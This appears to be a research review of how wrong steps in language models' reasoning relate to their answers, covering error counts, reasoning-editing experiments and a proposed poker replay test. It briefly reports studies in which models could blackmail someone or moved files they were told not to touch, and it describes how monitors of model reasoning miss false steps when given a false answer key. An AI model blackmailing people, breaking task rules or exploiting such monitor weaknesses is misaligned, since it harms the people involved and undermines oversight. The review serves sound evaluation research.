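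Okcu and colleagues estimated both quantities for gpt-oss-20b, which had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid, with the whole map visible at every step. Across 3,194 decisions, the average belief-action gap was 0.467 when they forced a move before any reasoning and 0.268 after reasoning. Yet their probes located the model's exact square 34.8 percent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 percent after. Reasoning seems to have improved the choice of action without improving the model's estimate of where it was. But this interpretation depends on a model of gpt-oss-20b's preferences that predicted only 29.2 percent of moves before reasoning and 45.2 percent after, compared with 25 percent for guessing among four directions.

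The researchers also interrupted the reasoning at many points, asked the model which move it preferred, and separately asked it six factual questions about the map. The preferred move changed 682 times. At least one factual answer changed between right and wrong in only 14 of these cases. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how often the answers changed while the preferred move stayed the same.

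Correct facts did not guarantee good moves. The preferred move changed from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of those cases all six answers stayed correct. Okcu and colleagues also describe three decisions in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then moved that way anyway.

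## Wrong steps behind correct answers in mathematics and science

Researchers have counted solutions to mathematics and science problems that contain a wrong step but reach the correct answer. Checking an answer against the key is usually easy, so most of the work is finding the wrong steps and deciding whether the answer relied on them. No published poker study has made a comparable count of how often a misread pot, stack or seat leaves the action unchanged.

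### Counts from 2022 to 2025

The earliest counts came from people who read solutions with correct answers. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) estimated that 8 percent of one model's correct answers to competition problems had incomplete or incorrect reasoning, rising to 30 percent at the hardest level. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reported that its best model made a wrong step in 3.4 percent of its solutions with correct answers to grade-school problems, against 14.0 percent for an earlier model. The 3.4 percent is an average over raters who often disagreed. It would be 0 percent if both raters had to see an error and 6.8 percent if one was enough.

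Among solutions with correct answers, the share containing a wrong step rises with the difficulty of the problem. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts read solutions by 12 models to problems from four collections. The experts found a wrong step in 3.5 percent of correct-answer solutions to grade-school problems, 18.8 percent for the competition problems in MATH, and 32.2 and 51.8 percent for two sets of mostly olympiad-level problems. Part of the increase may come from how errors were defined, because the experts also counted missing justifications, and harder problems need more justification. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30 percent of all solutions because the experts could not agree on them.

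In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted 131 flaws in a small model's solutions that reached the correct answer. Only 15 were errors that did not affect the answer, such as calculating x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value of x. Most of the others were invalid arguments that happened to work, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In 21 cases, the correct result appeared after steps that did not lead to it. The model may have already known some of these answers. When it had to answer without reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83 percent of the problems with such a jump, compared with 63 percent for the other flawed solutions.

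Mang and colleagues also trained a model with rewards for sound reasoning. The sudden jumps fell from 175 to 50, but errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118 as the solutions became longer and more detailed.

### Following a wrong step to the answer

Counting flawed solutions doesn't show whether their answers relied on the flaws. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) investigated this by turning chains of thought into graphs. They split each text into short steps, usually sentences, and labelled each by its role, such as planning, restatement, reasoning or conclusion. They then drew arrows from earlier steps to later ones that use, check or contradict them.

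In a graph of the seven-two example, arrows lead from the cards to the judgment that the hand is weak, and from there to the fold. No arrow leads from the misstated 98 chips to the fold, so that error is unused. A wrong step that leads to the final answer is neglected if the answer is correct and propagated if the answer is wrong.

The researchers built graphs for 1,260 chains of thought from five models. Each model worked on 30 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, 198 multiple-choice science questions from GPQA and 24 debate topics. The error counts cover only mathematics and science. Three of the models, QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, are reasoning models, trained to reason at length before answering. The other two are ordinary language models.

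| Model | Problems | Wrong steps | Unused | Neglected | Propagated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AIME | 123 | 79.7% | 9.8% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME | 215 | 89.3% | 3.7% | 7.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | AIME | 61 | 63.9% | 3.3% | 32.8% |
| QwQ-32B | GPQA | 3,398 | 82.8% | 6.0% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA | 2,928 | 86.4% | 5.3% | 8.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | GPQA | 1,409 | 75.2% | 7.7% | 17.1% |
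| Qwen2.5-32B | AIME | 83 | 33.7% | 3.6% | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | AIME | 200 | 90.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | GPQA | 438 | 39.0% | 23.3% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPQA | 405 | 28.9% | 11.6% | 59.5% |

In the reasoning models, 79.6 percent of wrong steps were unused, 6.0 percent were neglected and 14.4 percent propagated. Each figure is the average of the six percentages in its column. Lee and colleagues also report that 32.8 percent of the errors connected to a conclusion were neglected. This is the average of six separate ratios, so it differs from the 29 percent obtained by dividing 6.0 by 20.4. Pooling all 8,134 wrong steps instead gives 82.8 percent unused, 6.0 percent neglected and 11.2 percent propagated, with 34.9 percent of the connected errors neglected. About 95 percent of the pooled errors come from GPQA. The ordinary models show no consistent pattern. DeepSeek-V3, for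 example, left 90 percent of its errors unused on AIME but only 29 percent on GPQA.

### How reliable the graphs are

Four of the researchers first labelled 31 chains of thought by hand, with two working independently on each. Their agreement was 0.89 for the labels and 0.92 for the arrows, where 1 is perfect agreement. Language models from Google's Gemini 3 family labelled the rest. For each step, the program prompted the models to identify which earlier steps it depended on and how it was related to them.

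The best models scored 0.865 for labels and 0.646 for arrows against the human graphs, on a measure that penalises both omissions and false additions. The model that drew the arrows failed repeatedly on 289 of the 1,260 texts, so a cheaper, less accurate model produced both the labels and the arrows for those. A person then reviewed 30 automatic graphs, which scored 0.909 for labels and 0.869 for arrows against the corrected versions. These scores are probably too high, because someone correcting a graph is likely to leave debatable arrows in place.

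Another program judged whether each reasoning step was correct, using the question and the steps up to two arrows back. The researchers checked 153 steps it had marked wrong. They agreed that 61 percent were wrong, considered 19 percent somewhat wrong, and found no error in the other 20 percent.

Automatic judges did worse in *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), in which people labeled every checkable sentence in 13 long chains of thought. GPT-5 found 66 percent of the errors, but only 43 percent of the sentences it flagged were wrong. The researchers' own system found 80 percent of the errors, and 31 percent of its flags were correct.

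False alarms matter most for the neglected errors, because a correct step that the judge marks as wrong looks exactly like a neglected error if it supports a correct answer. At the 20 percent rate from the manual check, about 1,600 of the 8,134 steps marked wrong would be false alarms, more than three times the 489 neglected errors. Some of the neglected errors are surely real, but the 6.0 percent figure could be far too high.

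A second set of labels also cast doubt on that figure. When GPT-5.1 drew the graphs for DeepSeek-R1's AIME solutions, the unused share hardly changed, from 89.3 to 89.7 percent, but the neglected share rose from 3.7 to 9.2 percent and the propagated share fell from 7.0 to 1.1 percent. The finding that most wrong steps go unused therefore seems solid, but how the rest split between neglected and propagated depends heavily on the labeller.

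Most of the unused errors, however, are unlike the 98 chips. Lee and colleagues read 30 of them and found the following:

| Why the error had no path to the answer | Errors |
|---|---|
| The model switched to a different approach | 12 |
| The model noticed and corrected the error | 10 |
| The error depended on an assumption that the model later rejected | 3 |
| The error was an irrelevant fact | 2 |
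| The graph lacked an arrow | 3 |

Only the two irrelevant facts resemble a misread stack that the model never corrects or uses. If the sample is typical, such errors make up about 5 percent of the reasoning models' wrong steps, but two cases are too few for a precise estimate.

Corrections are common in these texts. The models checked an intermediate step about 19 times per chain of thought. When they explicitly replaced an earlier statement, the share of correct statements rose from 64 to 84 percent. Chen and colleagues describe a model that made a borrowing mistake in a subtraction puzzle, arrived at a digit of 10, and went back to revise earlier digits. Its final answer was still wrong because another borrowing error remained.

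An error that no later step uses can still affect the answer. A wrong calculation might lead a model to abandon a good approach and give an answer that doesn't rely on the calculation but would have been different without it. The arrows between steps also describe only how the text fits together. A test of how strongly each step influenced the wording of later steps predicted the arrows little better than linking each step to its nearest neighbours.

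### Correct physics answers with a false step

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, relied more on human experts and studied newer models. They gave 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote one solution per question in numbered steps, for a total of 237 solutions. They left out multiple-choice questions to reduce lucky guesses. They also checked the answer key and found it wrong or physically defective for 16 of the 99 questions they examined closely.

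For each solution, they recorded whether the answer was correct and which step, if any, contained the first false claim. A claim counts as false if it contradicts the problem, the relevant physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier reasoning. An abandoned approach counts as an error only if it contains a false claim. Plausible claims without proof don't count as errors, which makes this definition narrower than the one in *ProcessBench*.

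The annotators' instructions include an example that closely resembles a misread stack. In the problem, a body falls from height R, but the solution consistently uses 2R. A separate mistake in a later step determines the final number, but the annotators still had to mark the misread height as the first error.

Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 labelled all 237 by debating each one. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. GPT-5.5 therefore helped judge its own solutions, along with those of the other two models.

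Annotators usually agreed on whether a solution contained an error but often disagreed on where it was. In a pilot with six annotators, pairs agreed on the final answer 93.0 percent of the time, on the existence of an error 85.9 percent of the time, and on the exact step 43.4 percent of the time. In the main study, when the physicists and the models had labelled the same solution, they agreed on whether it contained an error 79.3 percent of the time. When both named a step, they chose the same one 51.4 percent of the time, compared with about 15 percent by chance.

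Of the 237 solutions, 130 had a correct answer and no false step, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a correct answer despite a false step. Those 24 make up 16 percent of the correct answers and 22 percent of the 107 solutions with an error. The second figure is closer to the survival rate needed for poker. Yeadon and colleagues sorted the 24 by how the error related to the answer.

| Where the error occurred | Solutions | Example |
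|---|---|---|
| In an exploratory passage, or in a claim the model later repaired | 8 | The model gave a rank as 1, then calculated it correctly several steps later |
| In a side claim | 7 | The model misdescribed a transmitted wave in a way that affected its phase, but the question asked for its amplitude |
| In a number or formula, without changing the answer | 7 | The model put the same unwanted factor, equal to 1 or −1, into both halves of a calculation, where it multiplied out to 1 |
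| In the main argument for the answer | 2 | The model argued about a violin's vibration amplitude when the question asked about a resonance frequency |

Excluding the eight exploratory or repaired errors, about 10 percent of the correct answers came with a false step. The model could have left out the side claims, as with the 98 chips. The unwanted factor is a case of two errors that cancel. Removing it from only one half could have reversed the sign of the result.

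In the violin problem, the model had to say whether the frequency goes up or down when the player mutes the bridge. It answered "down" because the amplitude decreases. The frequency does go down, but not for that reason, so the model was right by luck, which is unsurprising with only two possible answers.

The other failed argument involves a threshold, much like a poker decision. The task was to count how many of certain values lie below 14. The model wrongly claimed that two of the values were equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right. The same error would have produced a wrong answer if the limit had been 11.8.

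The 16 percent is uncertain because it comes from only 24 solutions, and the lead author settled the labels for 16 of them, compared with 42 of all 237 solutions. It could also be too low, because the people and models that labeled the solutions had access to the correct answers, and a correct answer can make a subtle error easier to overlook.

### Correct answers without the expected derivation

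A solution can also contain no false claims and still skip the reasoning that the problem is meant to test. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined correct answers that models reached through shortcuts such as guessing, numerical search or trying candidates. Such answers made up 8.2 to 44.1 percent of correct answers to hard questions, depending on the model. The automatic detector found only 61 percent of the shortcuts experts had identified, so Ren and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds.

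A shortcut is not necessarily an error, as one of the paper's examples shows. A model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby numbers and found six primes with the right product. The paper counts this as a failure to use number theory, but a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so the multiplication proves the answer. A poker model that always folds seven-two offsuit without working out its equity takes a similar shortcut. The percentages for shortcuts should therefore not be added to counts of false steps.

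### Monitors that know the answer

Yeadon and colleagues then tested how well eight other language models could find the errors. Models that read another model's reasoning and flag problems are called monitors. The monitors judged the 237 solutions first without the correct answer and then with it. The prompt included a warning that a correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. The table gives approximate averages.

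| Solutions | Flagged without the answer | Flagged with the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 65% | 95% |
| Correct answer with a false step | 52% | 44% |
| Correct answer without a false step | 35% | 24% |

Knowing the correct answer raised the monitors' detection rate by 29.9 percentage points when the solution's answer was wrong. For the 24 solutions with a correct answer but a false step, detection fell by 8.3 points (95 percent interval, −19.6 to +3.0). These results give no evidence that knowing the answer helped with the 24 solutions, and it may have made the monitors slightly worse.

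The overall score does not show this difference. It is the average of the share of flawed solutions that a monitor flagged and the share of clean ones that it passed, and it rose from 63.7 to 79.6 percent when the monitors had the answer. A trivial program that only compares the final answer with the key would score 88.8 percent, although it would miss all 24 solutions with a correct answer but a false step.

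Yeadon and colleagues ran a swapped-answer test on seven of the monitors, changing only the answer that the prompt described as known to be correct. For 82 solutions with wrong answers, the prompt presented each solution's own wrong answer as the correct one. The monitors flagged these solutions 65.9 percentage points less often than when they were given the true answer, and 38.9 points less often than when they were given no answer.

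The false answer even made monitors overlook errors they could otherwise find. In 177 cases, a monitor working without an answer had found the exact false step. The monitor passed only 2 of these solutions when the prompt supplied the true answer, but 98 when it supplied the matching false answer. The two most accurate monitors were just as vulnerable. Gemini 3.1 Pro's flagging rate fell from 84 percent with no answer to 27 percent with the false one, and Claude Fable 5's fell from 83 to 19 percent.

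The reverse swap used 50 solutions with correct answers and no known errors. Replacing each answer with a wrong one that another model had given to the same question raised flagging by 58.0 percentage points. In 82.9 percent of the newly flagged cases, the monitor located the error in a reasoning step rather than in the conclusion. Unless the experts had missed errors in these solutions, the mismatch led the monitors to report errors that did not exist.

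As Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge, a monitor can reasonably use a trusted answer as evidence, but its score then no longer measures how well it checks reasoning. In poker, showing the monitor the solver's action could have the same effect. A monitor that knows the solver folds may overlook a misread pot in the reasoning behind a fold. The game log poses less of this risk because it contains the facts to check and doesn't reveal the best action.

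### From a solution to a game decision

These rates cannot be used to estimate how often a misread stack leaves a poker action unchanged, because they concern different kinds of errors and much longer texts. The comparison still suggests some ways poker should differ.

A wrong step is more likely to lead to a correct answer when there are fewer possible answers. If a mistake made a model choose at random, it would still be right about one time in 1,000 on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and one time in four on a question with four options. A poker decision is closer to the second case. *ReasoningFlow* reports that, among errors that led to an answer, the share that led to a correct one was higher on the multiple-choice GPQA than on AIME for four of the five models. For Qwen2.5-32B, it was 38 percent on GPQA and 5 percent on AIME. Lee and colleagues attribute the higher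 share on GPQA to the multiple-choice format, although the two sets also differ in subject.

Whether a misread fact changes the answer also depends on the problem. If a body falls from rest through a height R, a solution that misreads R as 2R gets a final speed 41 percent too high. In poker, misreading the pot changes a simple call-or-fold decision only if the hand's equity lies between the true threshold for calling and the one calculated from the misread pot. Physics problems also tend to state only what the solver needs, while poker prompts list every stack and seat, whether or not they affect the decision. Errors about stated facts should therefore leave the answer unchanged more often in poker than in physics.

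That is an inference, because neither study reports a separate rate for misread facts. The program in *ReasoningFlow* judged steps that draw an inference, but a sentence such as "I have 98 chips left" gets a different label because it restates the prompt. The physics study counts misread facts as errors, but it groups the 24 cases by the effect of the error rather than its cause. Of the published examples, the violin solution, in which the model discussed the wrong quantity, is the closest to a misread fact.

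A large share of the errors in long chains of thought go unused, but this probably isn't true of poker explanations of one or two sentences, which leave little room to abandon an approach or correct a mistake. It may be true of the longer reasoning that some poker models produce before the explanation. Researchers could draw the same kind of graph for that reasoning, check the restated facts against the game log instead of having a language model check them, and see which errors have a path to the action.

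The physics and poker results also differ in how often models made errors. The physics questions were so hard that 45 percent of solutions contained an error, and 22 percent of those still had the correct answer, or 10 percent of all solutions. GPT-5.3 misread suits in only about 2 percent of its poker hands, so harmless suit errors affected at most about 2 percent of hands.

A mathematics problem also ends with its answer, but a poker hand can continue after a decision, so a suit error that makes no difference before the flop can still lead to a bad call later. A study that scored only the first decision would count that error as harmless.

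## Experiments that alter the reasoning and watch the answer

Reading the text can't settle whether a wrong step influenced the correct answer that follows it, so researchers keep the question or game state fixed, change a statement in the reasoning, and compare how often the model chooses each answer over many runs with and without the change. Nobody appears to have published such a test for misread poker hands, but similar ones exist for exam questions, mathematics and simple computer tasks.

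### Inserting mistakes

Tamera Lanham and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind for *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. A second model rewrote one sentence of the first model's reasoning to include a mistake. The first model then continued from that sentence and gave an answer.

In one of their examples, 30 percent of a fictional people own a TV, and 24 percent of those own at least four. The altered reasoning misstates the 24 percent given in the question as 20 percent. The model then calculated that 6 percent of the people own at least four TVs, instead of 7.2 percent. Since 6 percent was not among the options, it chose 4.67 percent. The correct option was slightly closer to 6, so a model that picked the nearest option would have been right despite the error.

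The last column of the table is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the mistake could appear.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Answers changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 31% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 23% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 68% | 71% | 21% |
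| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 20% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 15% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 90% | 11% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 7% |

Mistakes in the reasoning affected the answer most on tasks where the model did badly without reasoning. They had little effect on the easy science questions, which the model could get right without reasoning. They may have little effect on routine poker decisions, such as folding a seven and a two, for the same reason.

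Lanham and colleagues did not report how often the answer changed when the model continued from an unaltered sentence, so some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. They found that reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the larger one on seven of the eight sets. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović repeated this comparison of model sizes with three other families of models and found that the measure depends partly on accuracy and on a preference for certain letters.

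The reasoning in the 2023 experiment averaged four sentences, which left the model little room to catch a mistake. Newer models write much longer reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine reasoning models on mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine normally solved. They cut each model's own reasoning at one of five points, altered the last step and sampled eight continuations. Some alterations added a wrong step, and others added an invented fact, such as a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by nine.

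In most conditions, the models still gave the correct answer in at least five of eight continuations for nearly every problem. They recovered better from late alterations than from early ones, and larger models recovered better than smaller ones. Recovery often began with a phrase such as "wait" or "let me check", and some kinds of alteration more than tripled the length of the reasoning. The selection excluded problems the models find hard, and they would probably recover less often on those.

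### Following or rejecting a flawed argument

A correct final answer doesn't show whether the model rejected the false statement or never used it. So in *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) examined the text after the alteration as well as the answer. They tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on their benchmark of 7,186 problems in seven areas.

For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer, guided by three handwritten examples. GPT-5 rejected arguments that were incoherent, obviously wrong or too weak to point to one answer, which removed 1,313 of the 8,499 problems. Two people then reviewed each of 70 arguments, and 90 percent of their judgments were favourable.

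Han and colleagues placed the argument right after the marker that opens the model's reasoning, as though the model had begun with it, and let the model continue. They also ran each problem without the argument. A pair of runs counts as faithful if it meets three conditions:

- In the run without the flawed argument, the reasoning, any explanation and the answer support the same conclusion, or the model explains why it changed course.
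- The same is true of the run with the flawed argument, counting that argument as part of the reasoning.
- The model's new reasoning or its answer reaches a different conclusion from the first run.

The scores cover only pairs in which the inserted argument opposed the model's original conclusion, about 73 percent of the total. The table gives the percentage of these that counted as faithful. Models whose names begin with R1 are smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

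| Model | Code | Maths | Logic | Tables | Medical abstracts | Law | Paper review | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 25 | 48 | 89 | 90 | 78 | 90 | 91 | 73 |
| Llama-Nemotron-Super 49B | 26 | 45 | 77 | 69 | 82 | 80 | 98 | 69 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 29 | 33 | 71 | 82 | 63 | 91 | 75 | 64 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 38 | 30 | 82 | 44 | 76 | 71 | 81 | 61 |
| MiMo-RL-Zero | 21 | 34 | 71 | 61 | 70 | 78 | 67 | 59 |
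| R1-Llama-8B | 26 | 33 | 56 | 58 | 65 | 79 | 95 | 58 |
| R1-Llama-70B | 28 | 31 | 74 | 74 | 51 | 81 | 52 | 56 |
| MiMo-RL | 21 | 7 | 63 | 65 | 42 | 86 | 52 | 46 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21 | 38 | 73 | 58 | 44 | 49 | 3 | 42 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26 | 25 | 14 | 23 | 34 | 59 | 47 | 32 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22 | 16 | 9 | 34 | 14 | 40 | 71 | 28 |
| Magistral-Small | 12 | 7 | 27 | 43 | 15 | 45 | 47 | 26 |
| All models | 24 | 28 | 58 | 58 | 52 | 70 | 58 | 50 |

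Qwen3-8B often produced no reasoning at all when reviewing papers, so its 3 percent there means little.

These percentages don't measure how often errors change answers. If a model points out the flaw and returns to its original answer, the published formula counts the pair as unfaithful because the conclusion hasn't changed. A low score may therefore reflect good error correction. The pair can count as faithful if the model accepts the flaw and gives the wrong answer.

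Models most often failed by changing direction after the inserted argument without explaining why. In a silent correction, the model drops the false claim without mentioning it and gives the right answer. A poker model would do the same if it wrote that the pot was 300 and then acted on the true 150. The gpt-oss models and Magistral-Small often changed direction right after the insertion, while the Qwen and R1 models more often did so between the reasoning and the answer.

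Code and mathematics had the lowest scores. Han and colleagues suggest that solutions to such problems only work once local errors are fixed, which encourages silent corrections. The flawed arguments may also have been less convincing in these two domains. Human reviewers approved 65 percent of them for code and 75 percent for mathematics, compared with 95 to 100 percent in other domains, although each figure comes from only 20 judgments.

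Neither size nor accuracy predicted the scores well. The larger gpt-oss model scored lower than the smaller one, and the correlation with accuracy was close to zero after the researchers controlled for model and task. Scores were lower after reinforcement learning than after supervised training alone in both families where the researchers could compare versions, dropping from 60 to 46 percent for MiMo and from 61 to 51 percent for Olmo. The researchers ran each model once per problem in each condition, always choosing the most likely next word, so the results don't show how the insertion changed the probability of each answer.

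### Which sentences influence the answer

Researchers can also let the model write the alternative text. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) used this method with a 14-billion-parameter R1 model and ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25 to 75 percent of the time. For each sentence in 20 solutions, the researchers ran the model 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it. From the first group, they kept the runs in which the model wrote a sentence with a different meaning from the original, then compared the final answers in those runs with the answers in the second group.

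Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step changed the answers most, while recalled facts and calculations had less effect. In one problem, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Its reasoning was leading to the wrong answer, 20, until it decided to convert the number to decimal first. That decision sharply raised its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19.

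The category of recalled facts includes details of the problem, so a restated pot size would probably belong there. Such sentences have little influence on average, but that doesn't mean a misstated pot is harmless, because most of the recalled facts were presumably true, and a model that leaves one out can still read it in the prompt.

In another test, Bogdan and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured how much this changed its predictions for the words in each later sentence. Lee and colleagues found that the results of this test matched the arrows in their graphs little better than closeness in the text did. The test is itself an uncertain guide to influence, because it puts the model in a state that did not occur in training, and its results had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those from resampling.

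### Changing stated facts while an agent acts

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) describes the closest existing test to correcting or falsifying a poker model's chip count. The agents, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, had to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. After an agent finished reasoning, a program reversed any explicit statements it found about whether one particular file was locked, and the agent then chose a command. Across 337 edited texts, the decision whether to move that file changed only once.

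Edits to Qwen3-8B's reasoning about locked files made the forbidden move roughly 67 times as likely on average, but it remained so unlikely that the agent never chose it. This was partly because the edits left the plan intact. For example, one edited text described a file as "unlocked (don't touch)". The program that made the edits also missed some statements, such as those that called the file "it".

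Replacing all of the reasoning had a much larger effect. Mouseli and Moayedi gave each agent reasoning it had written for a version of the task in which the file was unlocked. Qwen3-8B then moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. Neither agent moved the file when given the reasoning it had written for the correct version.

In poker, if a researcher changes the pot size in a text that already ends with "so I fold", the model will probably still fold. If the researcher makes the same change before the model compares its equity with the pot odds, the model could form a different plan.

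Outdated statements could also mislead an agent that did not reason again. In 75 cases, Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, but a later event locked it. Without new reasoning, the agent moved the locked file 31 times if its notes were still in the prompt and 10 times if they were not. With both the notes and new reasoning, it moved the file 21 times. In the same way, a poker model whose earlier explanations stay in its prompt could carry a suit error from one betting round to the next.

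Okcu and colleagues inserted recommendations instead of facts. They interrupted gpt-oss-20b's reasoning about its next move on the grid, added a sentence stating that its second choice was correct, and made it choose immediately. When the move it would have made without the interruption had a probability below 70 percent at the time of the interruption, the model always switched to the recommended move. When that probability was 95 percent or more, it switched 62.5 percent of the time. Adding a neutral sentence instead changed the choice in 9.6 percent of cases.

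A wrong chip count would probably have less influence than a sentence that names the action. An error near the end of the reasoning should also have less influence than an earlier one, because the model's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through.

### Unnatural errors and hidden repairs

An inserted error may affect a model's answer less than an error the model made itself. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar possibility in scenarios where models could blackmail someone or expose wrongdoing. The researchers added sentences to the reasoning that might discourage these actions, such as expressions of doubt. Sentences written by people, by other models or by the same model in another context had little effect on the decision, while sentences the model itself had produced at that point in the reasoning had much larger effects and sometimes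 eliminated the behaviour.

Han and colleagues and von Recum and colleagues used flawed steps that came from other models, so their experiments may underestimate the harm done by a model's own errors. A poker test can avoid much of this problem because the logged misstatements are the model's own. To get a corrected version, a researcher can rerun the model from just before the misstatement until it writes the right value.

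Models can also reintroduce an idea that a researcher has deleted. Macar and colleagues found that this often happened later in the reasoning, so they kept resampling until the idea didn't return. A program that corrects a model's misreading of a poker pot would likewise have to check that the model doesn't repeat the error a few sentences later.

When an error in the reasoning leaves the answer unchanged, the model may have corrected the error or may not have relied on the reasoning at all. Removing the reasoning is one way to test whether it matters. In *Reason to Play* (2026), eight models learned simple video games from a record of their past observations and actions. When the record left out their earlier reasoning, no model solved more than half the levels of any game. When the record included it, several models solved over 80 percent of the levels in two of the games. The reasoning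 as a whole clearly helped, but a particular factual statement in it may not have.

Crude edits to the reasoning can also change decisions just by disrupting its format. *Why2Speak* (2026) examines models that choose whether to intervene or abstain. Shortening the reasoning changed 27.7 percent of decisions, and replacing it with neutral filler changed 40.3 percent. The paper attributes much of this effect to the disrupted format, because filler changed more decisions than shortening did. A poker test therefore needs a control edit that alters the wording but not the meaning. Mouseli and Moayedi used one when they put the words about locks in capital letters, which changed almost nothing.

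### A replay test for poker

The missing experiment would replay logged poker decisions in which the model misstated a stack, pot or seat. Suppose the pot is 150, the call is 50 and the model has 20 percent equity. The model writes that the pot is 170, then folds. The researcher would run four versions of this decision.

| Version | Pot in the prompt | Pot in the reasoning | Best play if the model uses the stated pot |
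|---|---|---|---|
| Error kept | 150 | 170 | Fold |
| Error corrected | 150 | 150 | Fold |
| Error made worse | 150 | 300 | Call |
| True pot changed | 300 | The model starts again | Call |

In the first three versions, the researcher cuts off the reasoning right after the pot size and has the model write the rest, including the action. The researcher can then use the pattern of actions to distinguish between most of the five explanations given earlier for why an error can leave the action unchanged. For example, if the model calls only in the last version, it probably relied on the prompt rather than its written reasoning.

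Changing the true pot takes some care, because the betting history has to add up to the new total and a different bet by the opponent would suggest that the opponent holds different cards. At a table with several players, the researcher can add chips from someone who has already folded. Suit errors are easier to test. GPT-5.3 held the queen of diamonds and nine of spades, so changing the queen to a spade would make the model's description true.

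The edited text must come before the action, since an explanation written afterwards can't have influenced it. The researcher must also be able to edit the model's reasoning, and Han and colleagues note that companies often prevent this for closed models. When Han and colleagues put the flawed reasoning in an earlier message instead, the models often treated it as the user's. The full test is therefore more practical with open-weight models such as Kimi K2, which played in *Poker Arena*. With closed models, a researcher could still change the true state or add a reminder of the correct value to the prompt.

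To measure the effect, let p(a) be the share of runs with the error kept in which the model takes action a, and q(a) the share with the error corrected. The distance between them is

D = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|,

where the sum covers all actions. It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two versions have no action in common. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* uses this measure, called total variation distance, in its experiments on altering a model's internal beliefs. If a poker model folds, calls and raises in 80, 15 and 5 percent of runs with the error, and in 70, 25 and 5 percent without it, D is 0.10.

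Some of that distance is due to chance. A model that folds 80 percent of the time and otherwise calls will show an average D of about 0.045 between two batches of 100 identical runs. The researcher should run the uncorrected version twice and subtract the distance between the two batches. This rough correction slightly understates large effects. Another batch with the same error in different words, such as "one hundred and seventy", would show how much rewording alone changes the model's choices.

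The number of runs needed depends on the question. With 100 misread decisions and 100 runs of each version, variation between runs would give the average change in folding rate a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, again assuming that the model folds about 80 percent of the time. An average effect of two points would be easy to detect. But if corrections made folding more common in some hands and less common in others, the average could be zero even though many actions changed, so the study should also report D.

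Testing whether correcting the error changed one particular action takes more runs. With 100 runs per version, the folding rate would differ by more than five points by chance over a third of the time. With 1,000, this would happen about once in 200 comparisons. The researcher could then set a limit in advance, such as five points, and count the decisions involving a misreading where the change stays within it. For the rest, a solver could estimate how many chips the correction gained or lost.

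## How such errors affect grading, training and monitoring

A model that misreads the pot but takes the same action it would have taken anyway loses no chips because of the error. The error can still matter to people who use the model's written reasoning to grade it, train it, or look for signs that it is about to do something harmful.

### Judges that overlook errors behind correct answers

Benchmarks in mathematics usually check only the final answer. A common score, Pass@k, estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model makes n attempts and c of them are correct, the estimate is

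Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A lucky guess counts as much as a sound solution. CoT-Pass@k is a stricter version that counts an attempt only if its answer is correct and a language model judges its reasoning to be sound. Suppose three of four attempts are correct but the judge approves only one of them. Pass@2 is then 1, because any two attempts include a correct one, while CoT-Pass@2 is 0.5.

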